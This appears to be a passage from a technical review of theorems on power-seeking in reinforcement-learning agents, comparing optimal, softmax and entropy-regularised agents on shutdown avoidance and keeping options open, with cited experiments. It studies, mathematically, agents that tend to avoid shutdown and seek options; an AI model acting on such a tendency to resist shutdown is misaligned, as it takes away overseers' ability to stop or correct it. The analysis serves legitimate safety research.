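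Thorstad thinks many of his remarks apply to the later theorems, and duplicates also make the Dreamland problem harder to answer for softmax agents. If all the dream states share one reward, a far-sighted optimal agent treats them like a single shutdown state, but an outcome-level softmax agent gives each its own share of probability. With 97 dream states and three final states on the right, its chance of going right falls towards 3/100 as the temperature rises. To avoid this, the modeller has to decide which outcomes count as the same and merge them before applying softmax.

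### Choosing one action at a time

Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. An outcome-level softmax agent is like the second driver. It may choose a strange destination, but it drives there without mistakes. A step-level softmax agent knows how good each destination is and where each road leads, but may take a wrong turn at any junction.

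Turner and Tadepalli illustrate a related difference with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every action except down leads to death. An agent that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward dies for most permutations of the action rewards. An agent that chooses among final outcomes usually goes down, because nearly all of the outcomes require being alive. The first agent is retargetable over actions and the second over outcomes, and they behave differently because the four fatal actions lead to fewer outcomes than down does. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, though also less useful in practice.

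The step-level softmax agent combines features of both. It draws from the list of actions, but it scores each action by Q*, which accounts for long-term consequences. At a low temperature, it behaves almost like the optimal agent and usually goes down. At a very high temperature, it takes each action with probability 1/5 and dies four times out of five, whatever its goal. An outcome-level agent at the same temperature would almost certainly survive.

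#### The two-branch example

In the two-branch example, both branches have one action at the start, so neither has an advantage in the list of actions. Write F* for the best of the n final states on the right, as before. Subtracting the Q* of going left from the Q* of going right gives

γ/(1−γ) × D, where D = (1−γ)R(M) + γR(F*) − R(L)

The optimal agent goes right whenever D is positive. The step-level agent goes right with probability

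P(right) = 1 / [1 + exp(−κD)], where κ = βγ/(1−γ)

D is the per-step advantage of going right and lies between −1 and 1. The effective inverse temperature κ converts this advantage into odds. It is larger than β when γ exceeds 1/2, because the agent collects the reward of its final state at every later step, so a small difference per step adds up. With β = 1, κ is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Two agents with the same β can therefore behave very differently if one is more far-sighted.

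Averaging P(right) over independent, uniform rewards shows how much of the optimal agent's preference survives. These are the results for n = 3 and γ = 0.9:

| Temperature α | Effective inverse temperature κ | Average probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.725 |
| Optimal agent | – | 0.725 |

The probability rises steadily with β from 1/2 to the optimal agent's value. When κ is well below 1, the agent's probability exceeds 1/2 by only about κ/4 times as much as the optimal agent's does. The outcome-level agent's probability also approaches 0.725 as its temperature falls, but it approaches 3/4 as its temperature rises, because three of the four paths go right.

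Adding options increases the difference between the two agents. With 1,000 final states on the right instead of three, and a temperature of 10, the outcome-level agent goes right more than 99 per cent of the time, and the step-level agent about 60 per cent. The extra states raise the value of the best final state on the right, but they don't add to the actions the step-level agent chooses between when it decides whether to go right.

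Raising the step-level agent's temperature pulls this average towards 1/2 but doesn't change the number of goals for which each branch is more likely. P(right) is above 1/2 exactly when D is positive, which is also exactly when the optimal agent goes right. So at any positive temperature, the step-level agent favours the same branch as the optimal agent under every reward function. In the Pac-Man game, raising the outcome-level agent's temperature changed the number of goals for which each branch was more likely but left the average at 2/3.

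#### Why the published theorem does not cover this case

The result for outcome-level softmax requires that a choice depend only on the utilities of the outcomes. The step-level agent violates this condition because its choice also depends on where each outcome is in the environment. Suppose L and the three final states on the right are equally good, M's reward makes no difference, and the agent chooses uniformly at each state. It then reaches L half of the time and each state on the right one time in six, even though all four have the same utility. The proof requires that swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their probabilities, and this fails for L and F₁.

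The more general theorem about retargetability has no such requirement, so we can check its conditions directly. Suppose the agent cares only about the final state. If it is more likely to go left, L must be better than every final state on the right. Swapping the utility of L with that of any of the n states on the right makes the agent more likely to go right. The n swaps give n different goals, so at least n times as many goals favour the right. This result covers the first choice at any positive temperature, but a goal can count as favouring the right even if the agent goes there with a probability of only 0.501.

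The same approach works for shutdown in environments with more actions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that reaches a new state and can either shut down or do something else. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal, they swap its reward with that of one of these other states. The agent then does better by avoiding shutdown, provided γ is high enough for the expected discounted number of visits to that state to exceed 1. With n such states, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the goals under consideration.

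Their proof concerns optimal policies, but its swaps also work for a step-level softmax agent making this one decision. If shutdown is the agent's most likely action, it must have the highest Q*. After the swap, at least one other action has a higher Q* than shutdown, so the agent is more likely to avoid shutdown. The temperature doesn't affect this comparison, but it does affect how large the preference is and whether it lasts when the agent has to make the decision again.

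#### An agent that expects its own mistakes

Q* is calculated assuming optimal choices later on, so the step-level agent overestimates how well it will use its options. *Human irrationality* (2021) models a different "Boltzmann-rational" planner, which replaces the maximum in the value calculation with an average weighted by the softmax probabilities. This planner accounts for its later mistakes when choosing its current action.

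This makes options less attractive, because an agent that cannot reliably choose well among its options gains less from having more of them. With the rewards used earlier to compare the three softmax agents, and again with γ = 0.9, the planner goes right with probability 0.75 at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.76 for the agent that uses Q*. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 0.47 and 0.53. The planner is now more likely to go left because it expects to miss the best final state more often than not.

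### How slips compound

The two-branch example ends after two choices, but an agent in operation may have many opportunities to shut down. Suppose it faces N of them in a row. Each time it can continue or shut down permanently, and continuing has a Q* higher by Δ. A slip, meaning a choice of shutdown, has probability 1/[1 + exp(βΔ)]. The agent avoids all N slips with probability

P(still running after N choices) = 1 / [1 + exp(−βΔ)]^N

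| βΔ | Chance of a slip at each choice | Running after 10 choices | Running after 100 | Running after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.62 | 0.008 | < 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

An agent that continues 95 per cent of the time strongly prefers to stay on, but it will almost certainly shut down within 100 choices. Mistakes in the other direction don't balance this out, because an agent that wants to shut down but continues by mistake can shut down at the next opportunity. Shutdown is permanent, so over many choices randomness makes it more likely, even when the agent's goal doesn't favour it.

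But a small increase in βΔ can offset a large increase in the number of choices. To have an even chance of getting through N choices, the agent needs βΔ to be about ln N + 0.37, which is 5.0 for 100 choices, 7.3 for 1,000 and 14.2 for a million. Compounding slips therefore prevent survival only when the temperature is fairly high relative to the value of continuing. They would not be a dependable safeguard against an agent that values staying on very highly.

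Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, study the opposite error, where an agent fails to shut down when it should. They observe that a policy that samples its actions may give every action a non-zero probability in every state, as when a language model samples its output. If safety required shutdown with certainty, every such policy would count as unsafe. They therefore allow a small probability of failure and ask how quickly it can grow when the environment changes slightly.

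Gunter and colleagues also prove a result for near-optimal policies, which applies to step-level softmax at low temperatures. If every policy within ε of the best return shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within ε/2 of the best takes fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. With m actions, softmax loses at most α ln m in Q* at each choice, or α ln m/(1−γ) in total. With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the total is about 2.3, out of a maximum return of 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At a low enough temperature, this loss is at most ε/2, so a softmax agent keeps an optimal agent's willingness to shut down, under the same conditions.

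#### Independent and repeated mistakes

The formula for N choices assumes that each slip is independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that this describes people poorly. In their example, a commuter with three routes to work takes a longer one four days in a row. A softmax model of the commuter's trips predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each deviation as an independent slip. Their alternative draws a whole policy with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. The commuter follows the same policy every day, so the model can use the earlier trips to predict the longer route. In a cooperative cooking game, this model predicted human players far more accurately than the softmax model.

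The difference affects how long agents survive. If every agent in a large group has an independent 1 per cent chance of shutting down by mistake at each choice, about 37 per cent are still running after 100 choices. If instead 1 per cent of the agents have a policy of shutting down at the first opportunity and the rest never shut down, the chance of a shutdown at the first choice is the same, but 99 per cent are still running after 100 choices. To predict how long an agent will last, we need to know both how often it makes mistakes and whether those mistakes are independent from one choice to the next or fixed by its policy.

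An outcome-level agent that scores only final states avoids compounding because it draws its final state once, however many choices it makes along the way. If it draws from plans instead, shutting down at the first, second or third opportunity may count as three separate plans. With five opportunities to shut down and three final states beyond them, the chance of surviving at a very high temperature is 3/8 when the agent draws from plans and 3/4 when it draws from final states.

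#### When noise removes retargetability

Enough slips by the step-level agent can weaken the majority of goals that favor survival, or even reverse it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Continuing is then worth at most 9 more than shutdown under any reward function. At a temperature of 5, the agent continues with probability at most 0.86 at each choice, so its maximum probability of surviving is 0.54 over four choices and 0.47 over five. Over five choices, every reward function therefore makes shutdown more likely than survival, and permuting the rewards can no longer change that.

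Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar limit in *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to train an agent to leave the first room. No choice of rewards for the items in the game changes this, so DQN can't be retargeted beyond that room. An algorithm that explores better can train an agent to find a sword in another room. That agent stays in the first room if a key there has a higher reward than the sword, and goes to the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable and therefore show stronger tendencies to seek power.

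Lowering the temperature has the same effect on the step-level agent. With γ still at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, its chance of getting through five choices can reach 0.999. For any finite orbit without ties and any fixed number of choices, there is a temperature below which the agent follows the optimal agent's path more often than not under every reward function in the orbit. No single temperature works for all orbits, because temperature matters only relative to the scale of the rewards.

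## Why does an entropy bonus reward keeping options open?

A step-level softmax agent scores an action by the best path that follows it, so an extra option at M makes going right more attractive only if it is better than all the others. An entropy-regularised agent also counts the entropy bonuses it expects later. If a state has many good actions, the agent can choose unpredictably there while losing little reward, so it values that state more than a state with only one action of that quality. The soft Bellman equation, which defines the agent's values recursively, gives the size of this effect.

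### The soft Bellman equation

Start with a single decision in state s, and suppose we already know the soft Q-value, Q(s,a), of every action a. The agent chooses its action probabilities π(a) to maximise

average of Q(s,a) + α × entropy of π

Spreading probability over more actions raises the entropy, but it lowers the average if some of those actions are worse. To find the best compromise, write Z for the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/α) over all actions, and p(a) for the softmax probability exp(Q(s,a)/α)/Z. Then Q(s,a) = α log p(a) + α log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

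α log Z − α × Σ π(a) log[π(a)/p(a)]

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from p. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The agent therefore does best by setting π equal to p, which is the softmax rule, and the value it obtains is

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The Q-values depend in turn on the values of the next states s′:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ × average of V(s′)

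These two lines form the soft Bellman equation. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues derive it from the same objective in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), discounting the entropy at the same rate as the reward. The equation for an optimal agent has a maximum in place of the logarithm of a sum, and the two equations converge as α falls to 0.

Because the equation sums over actions before taking the logarithm, a state's value rises with the number of good actions. At α = 1, a state with one action worth 5 has a value of 5, and a state with three such actions has a value of 5 + log 3, or about 6.10. If two of the three actions are worth 0 instead, the value is only about 5.01, so bad options add almost nothing. The agent therefore prefers a state with three actions worth 5 to a state with one action worth 6. An optimal agent would prefer the single better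 action, and so would the entropy-regularised agent at any temperature below about 0.91. The value of a state with m actions exceeds the value of its best action by at most α log m, and reaches that limit only if all m actions are equally good.

### The two-branch example without rewards

If every reward in the two-branch example is zero, only the bonus can influence the agent. The final states have one action each, so their entropy and their value are zero. At M, the agent has n equally good actions, so V(M) = α log n. Going right is therefore worth γα log n and going left is worth 0, which gives odds of

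exp(γα log n / α) = n^γ to 1

in favour of the right. The temperature cancels, so the result holds at any α above 0. It also holds if all states give the same reward, because equal rewards add the same amount to both branches.

*Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) gives an economic version of this example with n = 2. A student can either take one job now or go to college and choose between two jobs later. If the jobs are equally good and college is as pleasant as working in the meantime, the standard economic model gives odds of 2^γ to 1 in favour of college.

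The table compares these probabilities with how often going right is optimal when rewards are independent and uniform.

| Discount factor γ | Entropy bonus only, n = 3 | Optimal agent, n = 3 | Entropy bonus only, n = 99 | Optimal agent, n = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
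| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As the discount factor γ rises from 0 towards 1, both agents' probability of going right starts at 1/2 and approaches n/(n+1). The far-sighted optimal agent goes right when the best of the n + 1 final states is there, whereas the entropy-regularised agent becomes equally likely to take each of the n + 1 paths. Between these limits, the two probabilities are close for three options but not for 99. Because n^γ grows without limit for any γ above 0, enough extra options can make up for short-sightedness in the entropy-regularised agent, though not in the optimal one.

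The two columns also measure different things. The optimal agent's figure is the share of reward functions under which it always goes right, and under the rest it never does. The other figure is the probability that a single agent with no goal goes right. Thorstad's objection that permuted goals reveal little about an actual agent does not apply to this second figure, because the agent's preference comes from the bonus and involves no permutation. But rewards can easily outweigh this preference. With n = 3, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step at L and 0 elsewhere goes left more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

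### Softmax over whole trajectories

Suppose every episode ends, so that returns stay finite. In the two-branch example, this means each final state gives its reward once. When γ = 1 and the world is deterministic, the agent's step-by-step choices are then equivalent to a single softmax draw over whole trajectories.

The soft policy takes action a with probability exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/α). In a deterministic world with γ = 1, the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) equals R(s) + V(s′) − V(s). To find the probability of a whole trajectory, we multiply the probabilities of its actions, which adds up these differences. The value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state remain:

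P(trajectory) = exp(return/α) / exp(V(start)/α)

The denominator is the same for every trajectory, so the agent draws trajectories with probability proportional to exp(return/α). *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the same formula by treating the choice of actions as statistical inference.

If all returns are equal, this rule reduces to counting paths. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019) illustrates it with a small decision tree. The first of three actions leads to a state with two possible endings, each worth 1. The second leads to a single ending worth 1, and the third to a single ending worth 0. At a very high temperature, the agent takes the three actions with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, in proportion to the number of endings each leads to. A step-level softmax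 agent would take each with probability 1/3.

As the temperature falls to zero, the entropy-regularised agent's action probabilities approach 2/3, 1/3 and 0, while the step-level agent's approach 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Both agents are optimal in this limit, but the entropy-regularised agent still favours the optimal action with the larger number of optimal paths. Even a very small entropy bonus can therefore affect which action the agent chooses if its goal leaves it indifferent.

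This equivalence lets us apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem for outcome-level softmax, with trajectories as the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli also define retargetability for sets of trajectories when they discuss trained policies. Suppose the agent in the two-branch example cares only about the final state. Swapping the reward of L with that of any of the n states on the right then swaps the returns of the two trajectories ending in those states, and so swaps their probabilities. At every positive temperature, at least n times as many goals favour the right as favour the left. Averaged over an orbit, the probability of going right is exactly n/(n+1).

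The argument holds only if each trajectory's return can vary independently of the others. If M has its own reward, every path on the right includes that reward, so swapping the rewards of two final states no longer swaps two returns. The theorem also counts trajectories rather than final states, so a final state reached by two routes counts twice, much as a duplicated action does.

The result also depends on how we treat an agent that runs forever. With γ = 1, its total reward and entropy can be infinite, so Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, maximise the average per step instead. In the two-branch example without rewards, this removes the preference for the right branch. The agent ends up in a state with one action whichever way it goes, so its long-run average bonus is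 always zero. The choice at M happens only once, so it adds to the agent's total bonus but doesn't change the long-run average, which depends only on choices the agent keeps making.

### What changes with discounting or chance

With γ below 1, the intermediate values cancel only if we raise each action's probability to the power γ^t, where t is the number of steps before the action. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the resulting product the "discounted likelihood" of a trajectory. It is proportional to exp(discounted return/α), but it is not a probability, because powers below 1 move the later action probabilities closer to 1.

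In the two-branch example with no rewards, n = 3 and γ = 0.5, all four paths have a discounted likelihood of 0.37, which sum to 1.46. The actual probabilities are 0.37 for the left path and 0.21 for each of the three right paths. The paths have equal returns but unequal probabilities, so the condition behind the theorem for outcome-level softmax does not hold.

The relative probability of two paths also depends on what other paths exist. The left path is n^(1−γ) times as likely as any one path on the right. At γ = 0.5, this ratio is 1.7 with 3 options at M and 10 with 100 options. This example shows that, for discounted agents, independence of irrelevant alternatives at each state does not imply the same independence for whole trajectories, a question Pitis leaves open.

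Rahme and Adams avoid the problem by replacing the discount factor with a fixed penalty for each step. Each step multiplies a trajectory's weight by c, and the agent still draws trajectories in proportion to their weights. In the two-branch example, the paths on the right are one step longer, so without rewards the odds of going right are nc to 1. Unlike n^γ, these odds can be below 1. Their condition for keeping the total weight finite in any environment is that c is less than 1 divided by the largest number of actions in a state. If that number is n, the agent favours the left. So although discounting and the step penalty both make an agent impatient, they can have opposite effects on its preference for keeping options open.

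Levine shows that an agent becomes too optimistic if the trajectory formula is extended to random environments in the obvious way, by multiplying exp(return/α) by the probability that the environment produces that trajectory. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route or take a shortcut. The shortcut is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a state worth −100, so on average it is worth −49.5. At α = 1, the extended formula values it at log(½e¹ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰), or about 0.31. This is only about log 2 less than the value of the safe route, because the formula in effect treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome.

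Levine corrects this by fixing the environment's probabilities and letting the agent vary only its own action probabilities. This leads back to the soft Bellman equation, with an ordinary average over next states. The agent's trajectory distribution is then as close as possible to the one in the extended formula, but generally cannot match it.

Levine notes that discounting is a special case of this problem, because if γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, a discounted deterministic world is equivalent to an undiscounted random one.

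Turner and Tadepalli's result for softmax therefore does not carry over directly to discounted or random environments, and no proof for entropy-regularised policies in those environments appears to have been published. But the swapping argument for optimal agents extends easily to entropy-regularised policies, because adding an action never lowers a soft value.

Suppose going left and going right lead to separate regions, and the right-hand region contains a relabelled copy of the left-hand one with the same timing. If a reward function makes the agent favour the left, swapping the rewards of the left-hand region with those of the copy makes it favour the right. Before the swap, the left has a higher soft value than the right, which is worth at least as much as the copy inside it. After the swap, the right is worth at least what the left was worth before, and the left is worth only what the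 copy was worth. This holds at every γ above 0 and every temperature, whether or not transitions involve chance, so in each orbit at least as many reward functions favour the right as favour the left.

We can get the stronger factor of n in the version of the two-branch example where the agent waits at K before reaching L. Suppose only final states have rewards, and write x(L) and x(Fᵢ) for the values of those states. The odds of going right are then

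[Σ exp(γ(x(Fᵢ) − x(L))/α)]^γ to 1

The expression in brackets gives the odds for an outcome-level softmax agent with utilities x and a temperature of α/γ. Raising odds to a positive power can change how far they are from 1, but not whether they are above or below it. The two agents therefore favour the right under the same reward functions, and at least n times as many reward functions lead them to favour the right as the left.

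The matched timing is essential. In the original example, L comes a step earlier, and at a low enough temperature the entropy-regularised agent favours the same branch as the optimal agent. At γ = 0.5, this can be the left branch for most reward functions in an orbit.

### Pitis's axioms: chance and choice

The bonus depends on the agent's own choices, not on the variety of possible outcomes. Suppose M has only one action, which leads at random to one of the n final states. The outcomes are as varied as before, but with no rewards, V(M) is now zero and the agent is equally likely to go left or right.

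This distinction is hard to justify within standard decision theory. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theory, the value of a lottery is the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions worth 5, its situation should therefore be worth 5, but the soft Bellman equation gives 5.69 at α = 1. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out that ordinary reinforcement learning can be grounded in the axioms of utility theory, while the maximum-entropy version has no such foundation.

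Pitis proposes one. He separates chance, where the environment determines what happens, from choice, where the agent does. An agent that chooses for itself could still do something else, so he argues that it should value a choice at least as much as a lottery with the same probabilities. He calls the difference in value the option premium. In the example above it is 0.69, and in general it equals α times the entropy of the agent's choice.

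His axioms fall into four groups:

- The agent follows expected-utility theory when it compares fixed plans whose outcomes depend only on chance.
- Its preferences between plans stay consistent as time passes.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to both choices and values. For choices, the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values. For values, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if it could no longer take that action. Pitis calls the second part Value IIA.
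- Better actions are more probable, and improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

Pitis also assumes that the agent averages over chance outcomes in the usual way when it will face further choices. He then proves that, with at least three possible actions and γ below 1, an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it follows the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation at some positive temperature.

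The proof first shows that the condition on relative probabilities forces the action probabilities to be exponential in the Q-values, an argument that goes back to Luce. Value IIA then fixes the premium. A set of actions must have the same final value whatever order we add the actions in. Pitis shows that this is possible only if removing an action that the agent chooses with probability p lowers the set's value by −α log(1−p).

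We can recover the value of M from this formula. With two equally good actions, each has probability 1/2, so the second adds α log 2. A third adds α log(3/2), a fourth adds α log(4/3), and so on. With n actions, the total is α log n, which produces the odds of n^γ.

### How convincing is Value IIA?

Pitis describes Value IIA as a strong assumption on which much of his proof depends. He offers two alternatives but shows that each is equivalent to Value IIA given the remaining assumptions, so they clarify what it means without independently supporting it.

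The main reason for doubt is that agents can make identical softmax choices and still differ in how much they value having options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki study a family of such agents, which differ in a "choice aversion" parameter κ. In the notation used here, an agent with parameter κ subtracts κα log m from the value of a state with m actions. This affects how likely the agent is to enter the state, but not how it chooses among the m actions once there. In the two-branch example without rewards, the odds of going right become n^(γ(1−κ)) to 1.

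At κ = 0, this is the entropy-regularised agent. At κ = 1, the agent is indifferent between the branches, and at κ = 2 it avoids the one with more options. For n = 3 and γ = 0.9, the probabilities of going right are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 respectively. All three agents choose uniformly once they reach M, so observing their choices there cannot distinguish them.

An agent with κ = 0 may enjoy variety or expect each new option to bring another chance of a pleasant surprise. An agent with κ = 1 acts as if paying attention to a choice takes effort and choosing at random takes none, and it gains nothing from having more equally good options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they would sometimes prefer one excellent option alone to the same option with several terrible ones, because choosing takes effort and people make mistakes.

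Value IIA excludes the agent with κ = 1, because that agent's probability of choosing an action does not depend only on how much value it would lose without that action. If it has three equally good actions, it chooses each with probability 1/3, and if it has ten, it chooses each with probability 1/10, but in both cases removing one action loses no value. This does not seem irrational, since an equally good action is still available. An agent that wants to avoid mistakes has good reason to reject the axiom.

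Pitis's last group of axioms also assumes that extra options cannot hurt. He treats removing an action as equivalent to making it extremely bad, so if improving an action never lowers the value of a state, adding one never does either. This rules out every agent with κ above 0. Value IIA then determines the exact size of the premium. Pitis accepts that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable, and leaves the agent's designer to choose between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations.

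The derivation of n^γ does not depend on this dispute, because an agent with an entropy bonus in its objective favours the larger branch whether or not the axioms are convincing. The dispute matters when we know only that an agent chooses by softmax. In the previous section, the planner that expected its own mistakes also chose by softmax, but it received no bonus, and at a high temperature it favoured the branch with fewer options. Softmax choice alone is therefore not evidence that an agent values having options.

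Eysenbach and Levine offer a different justification, based on uncertainty about the goal. Suppose exactly one trajectory will succeed, and the agent does not know which but keeps trying until it finds it. They show that the fixed policy with the fewest expected attempts, if one exists, draws each trajectory in proportion to the square root of its probability of being the right one. In the two-branch example with n = 3 and four equally likely targets, this policy takes each path a quarter of the time and needs four attempts on average, compared with five for choosing uniformly at each state. The agent therefore has a good reason to go right three times out of four, but only if it cannot learn from its failures. An agent that remembered which paths it had tried would need 2.5 attempts on average.

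The entropy bonus draws the agent towards states where it can choose, but once there, the agent prefers to choose early rather than keep its options open. This is because it receives the bonus when it chooses, and discounting makes an earlier bonus worth more. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that an agent with κ = 0 prefers to choose early if the outcome arrives at the same time either way. For example, suppose the agent will receive one of three equally good outcomes after 11 steps, and it can commit to one after the first step or wait until the last. At γ = 0.9, it is about 1.9 times as likely to commit early as to wait.

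## How do entropy-maximising agents behave in experiments?

The two-branch example is simple enough to solve by hand, and its agent cannot fail before reaching a final state. Researchers have also studied entropy-seeking agents in larger simulated environments, where a bad move can end the agent's activity. Some of these agents pursue reward as well as entropy, while others pursue entropy alone.

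### Why an entropy bonus keeps agents away from danger

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) studies environments that contain failure states. It calls a state viable if the agent can avoid failure from there forever, and an action viable if it leads from one viable state to another. If the agent may take only viable actions, the entropy of its choice in a state with k such actions is at most log k. States close to danger have fewer viable actions, so they offer a smaller entropy bonus. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid them and, to a lesser extent, the states that lead to them.

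The first test is a gridworld based on a textbook problem. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the right-hand column, while three cells in the middle of the bottom row form a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the target, and γ is 0.95. In the "fenced" version, the agent cannot choose to step off the cliff, so a cell beside it has three actions instead of four. This lowers the maximum entropy there from log 4, or 1.39, to log 3, or 1.10. At α = 4, one of the temperatures in the study, this lowers the maximum entropy bonus by 1.15, slightly more than the penalty for one extra move.

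As the temperature rose, the agent's most likely path moved away from the cliff and became longer. When the agent maximised entropy alone, its most likely moves from the left side of the grid led to the top-left corner instead of the target. Reaching the target would have given it four actions at every later step but required passing near the cliff, and the discount factor γ determines which of these matters more.

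Massiani and colleagues also considered a simpler measure of safety, which counts the viable actions in each state the agent visits. They rejected it because an agent could score well by passing through states where most of the viable actions lead to states with few options. An agent can only earn an entropy bonus from those actions by giving them some probability, which means it sometimes takes them and ends up with few options.

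### What a higher temperature guarantees

Massiani and colleagues prove that raising the temperature never lowers the discounted entropy of the optimal safe policy. Take two temperatures, α₁ < α₂, and write G and S for the expected return and discounted entropy of the policy that is optimal at each. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature, so

G₁ + α₁S₁ ≥ G₂ + α₁S₂

G₂ + α₂S₂ ≥ G₁ + α₂S₁

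Adding these and cancelling the returns gives (α₂ − α₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so S₂ is at least as large as S₁. The first inequality then implies that G₂ is no larger than G₁. A higher temperature can therefore increase entropy, but it either lowers the return or leaves it unchanged.

The paper defines a policy with more discounted entropy as more robust, so its proof shows that robustness in this sense rises with temperature. The proof does not show that the agent copes better with disturbances, which the paper leaves to experiments.

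The proof also assumes that the agent cannot take unsafe actions. Designers often don't know in advance which actions are unsafe, so they penalise failure instead. At any given temperature, a large enough penalty makes the probability of every unsafe action as small as the designer likes. Under softmax this probability never reaches zero, but a finite penalty is enough to make the agent's most likely action safe in every viable state.

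In the version of the cliff without a fence, Massiani and colleagues found that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty. An agent that falls stays at the bottom forever, but it still has four actions there, all of which do nothing, so it continues to collect the full entropy bonus of α log 4 per step. Only the penalty gives it a reason to avoid falling. As the temperature rises, the penalty shrinks relative to the bonus and the agent's choices become nearly uniform, so beside the cliff it steps off about one time in four. The penalty has to grow with the temperature to remain effective.

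Discounting can weaken the penalty further. An agent may pass the point of no return long before it fails, and at γ = 0.95 a penalty that arrives 20 steps later has only 36 per cent of its weight. If the penalty applies only at failure, the smallest penalty that works grows exponentially with the longest such delay.

### The pendulum and the hopper

Massiani and colleagues then trained agents to control two simulated machines, using soft actor-critic, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. They set γ to 0.99 and trained 25 agents at each temperature. Failure ended the episode, so these agents lost all their later bonuses, unlike the agent at the bottom of the cliff.

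The pendulum starts upright and gets the highest reward for leaning at 40 degrees, which its motor is too weak to hold. Leaning past 90 degrees counts as failure and carries a penalty of 90. The hopper is a one-legged robot that gets reward for moving forward and staying upright. The penalty for failing to stay upright is 500 in the main description but 300 in the list of training settings.

All the pendulum agents leaned towards the target, but they stood more upright as the temperature rose. To test robustness, the researchers had each trained agent take its most likely action and added a random disturbance at every step. They ran 100 episodes for each agent and disturbance level. The table gives the average share of episodes without failure when the disturbances were up to half or all of the agent's maximum control force.

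| Temperature α | Pendulum, half | Pendulum, full | Hopper, half | Hopper, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The pendulum results clearly support the predicted trend. The hopper results are less regular and vary widely between training runs. Even without disturbance, the hopper avoided failure in only 89 per cent of episodes at α = 1.0, compared with almost all episodes at α = 0.8. Massiani and colleagues attribute this variation to poor solutions that the algorithm sometimes found during training. Their proofs concern exact solutions in environments with finitely many states and actions, so the proofs don't rule out such results.

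The tests removed the agent's own randomness, so the differences in behaviour between temperatures must come from changes in its preferred actions. These preferences depend on the temperature, unlike those of a step-level softmax agent, and they remain if a designer later makes the agent deterministic.

This robustness came with lower reward. The hopper moved more slowly at higher temperatures, and in some runs it learned to stand still and collect only the reward for staying healthy. Keeping options open can therefore make an agent passive if acting puts those options at risk.

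### Agents without any external reward

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, remove the external reward altogether. Their "maximum occupancy principle" (MOP) proposes that agents act in order to spread themselves over as many future paths of actions and states as possible. The agent maximises

expected total of γᵗ × [α × entropy of the action choice + w × entropy of the next state]

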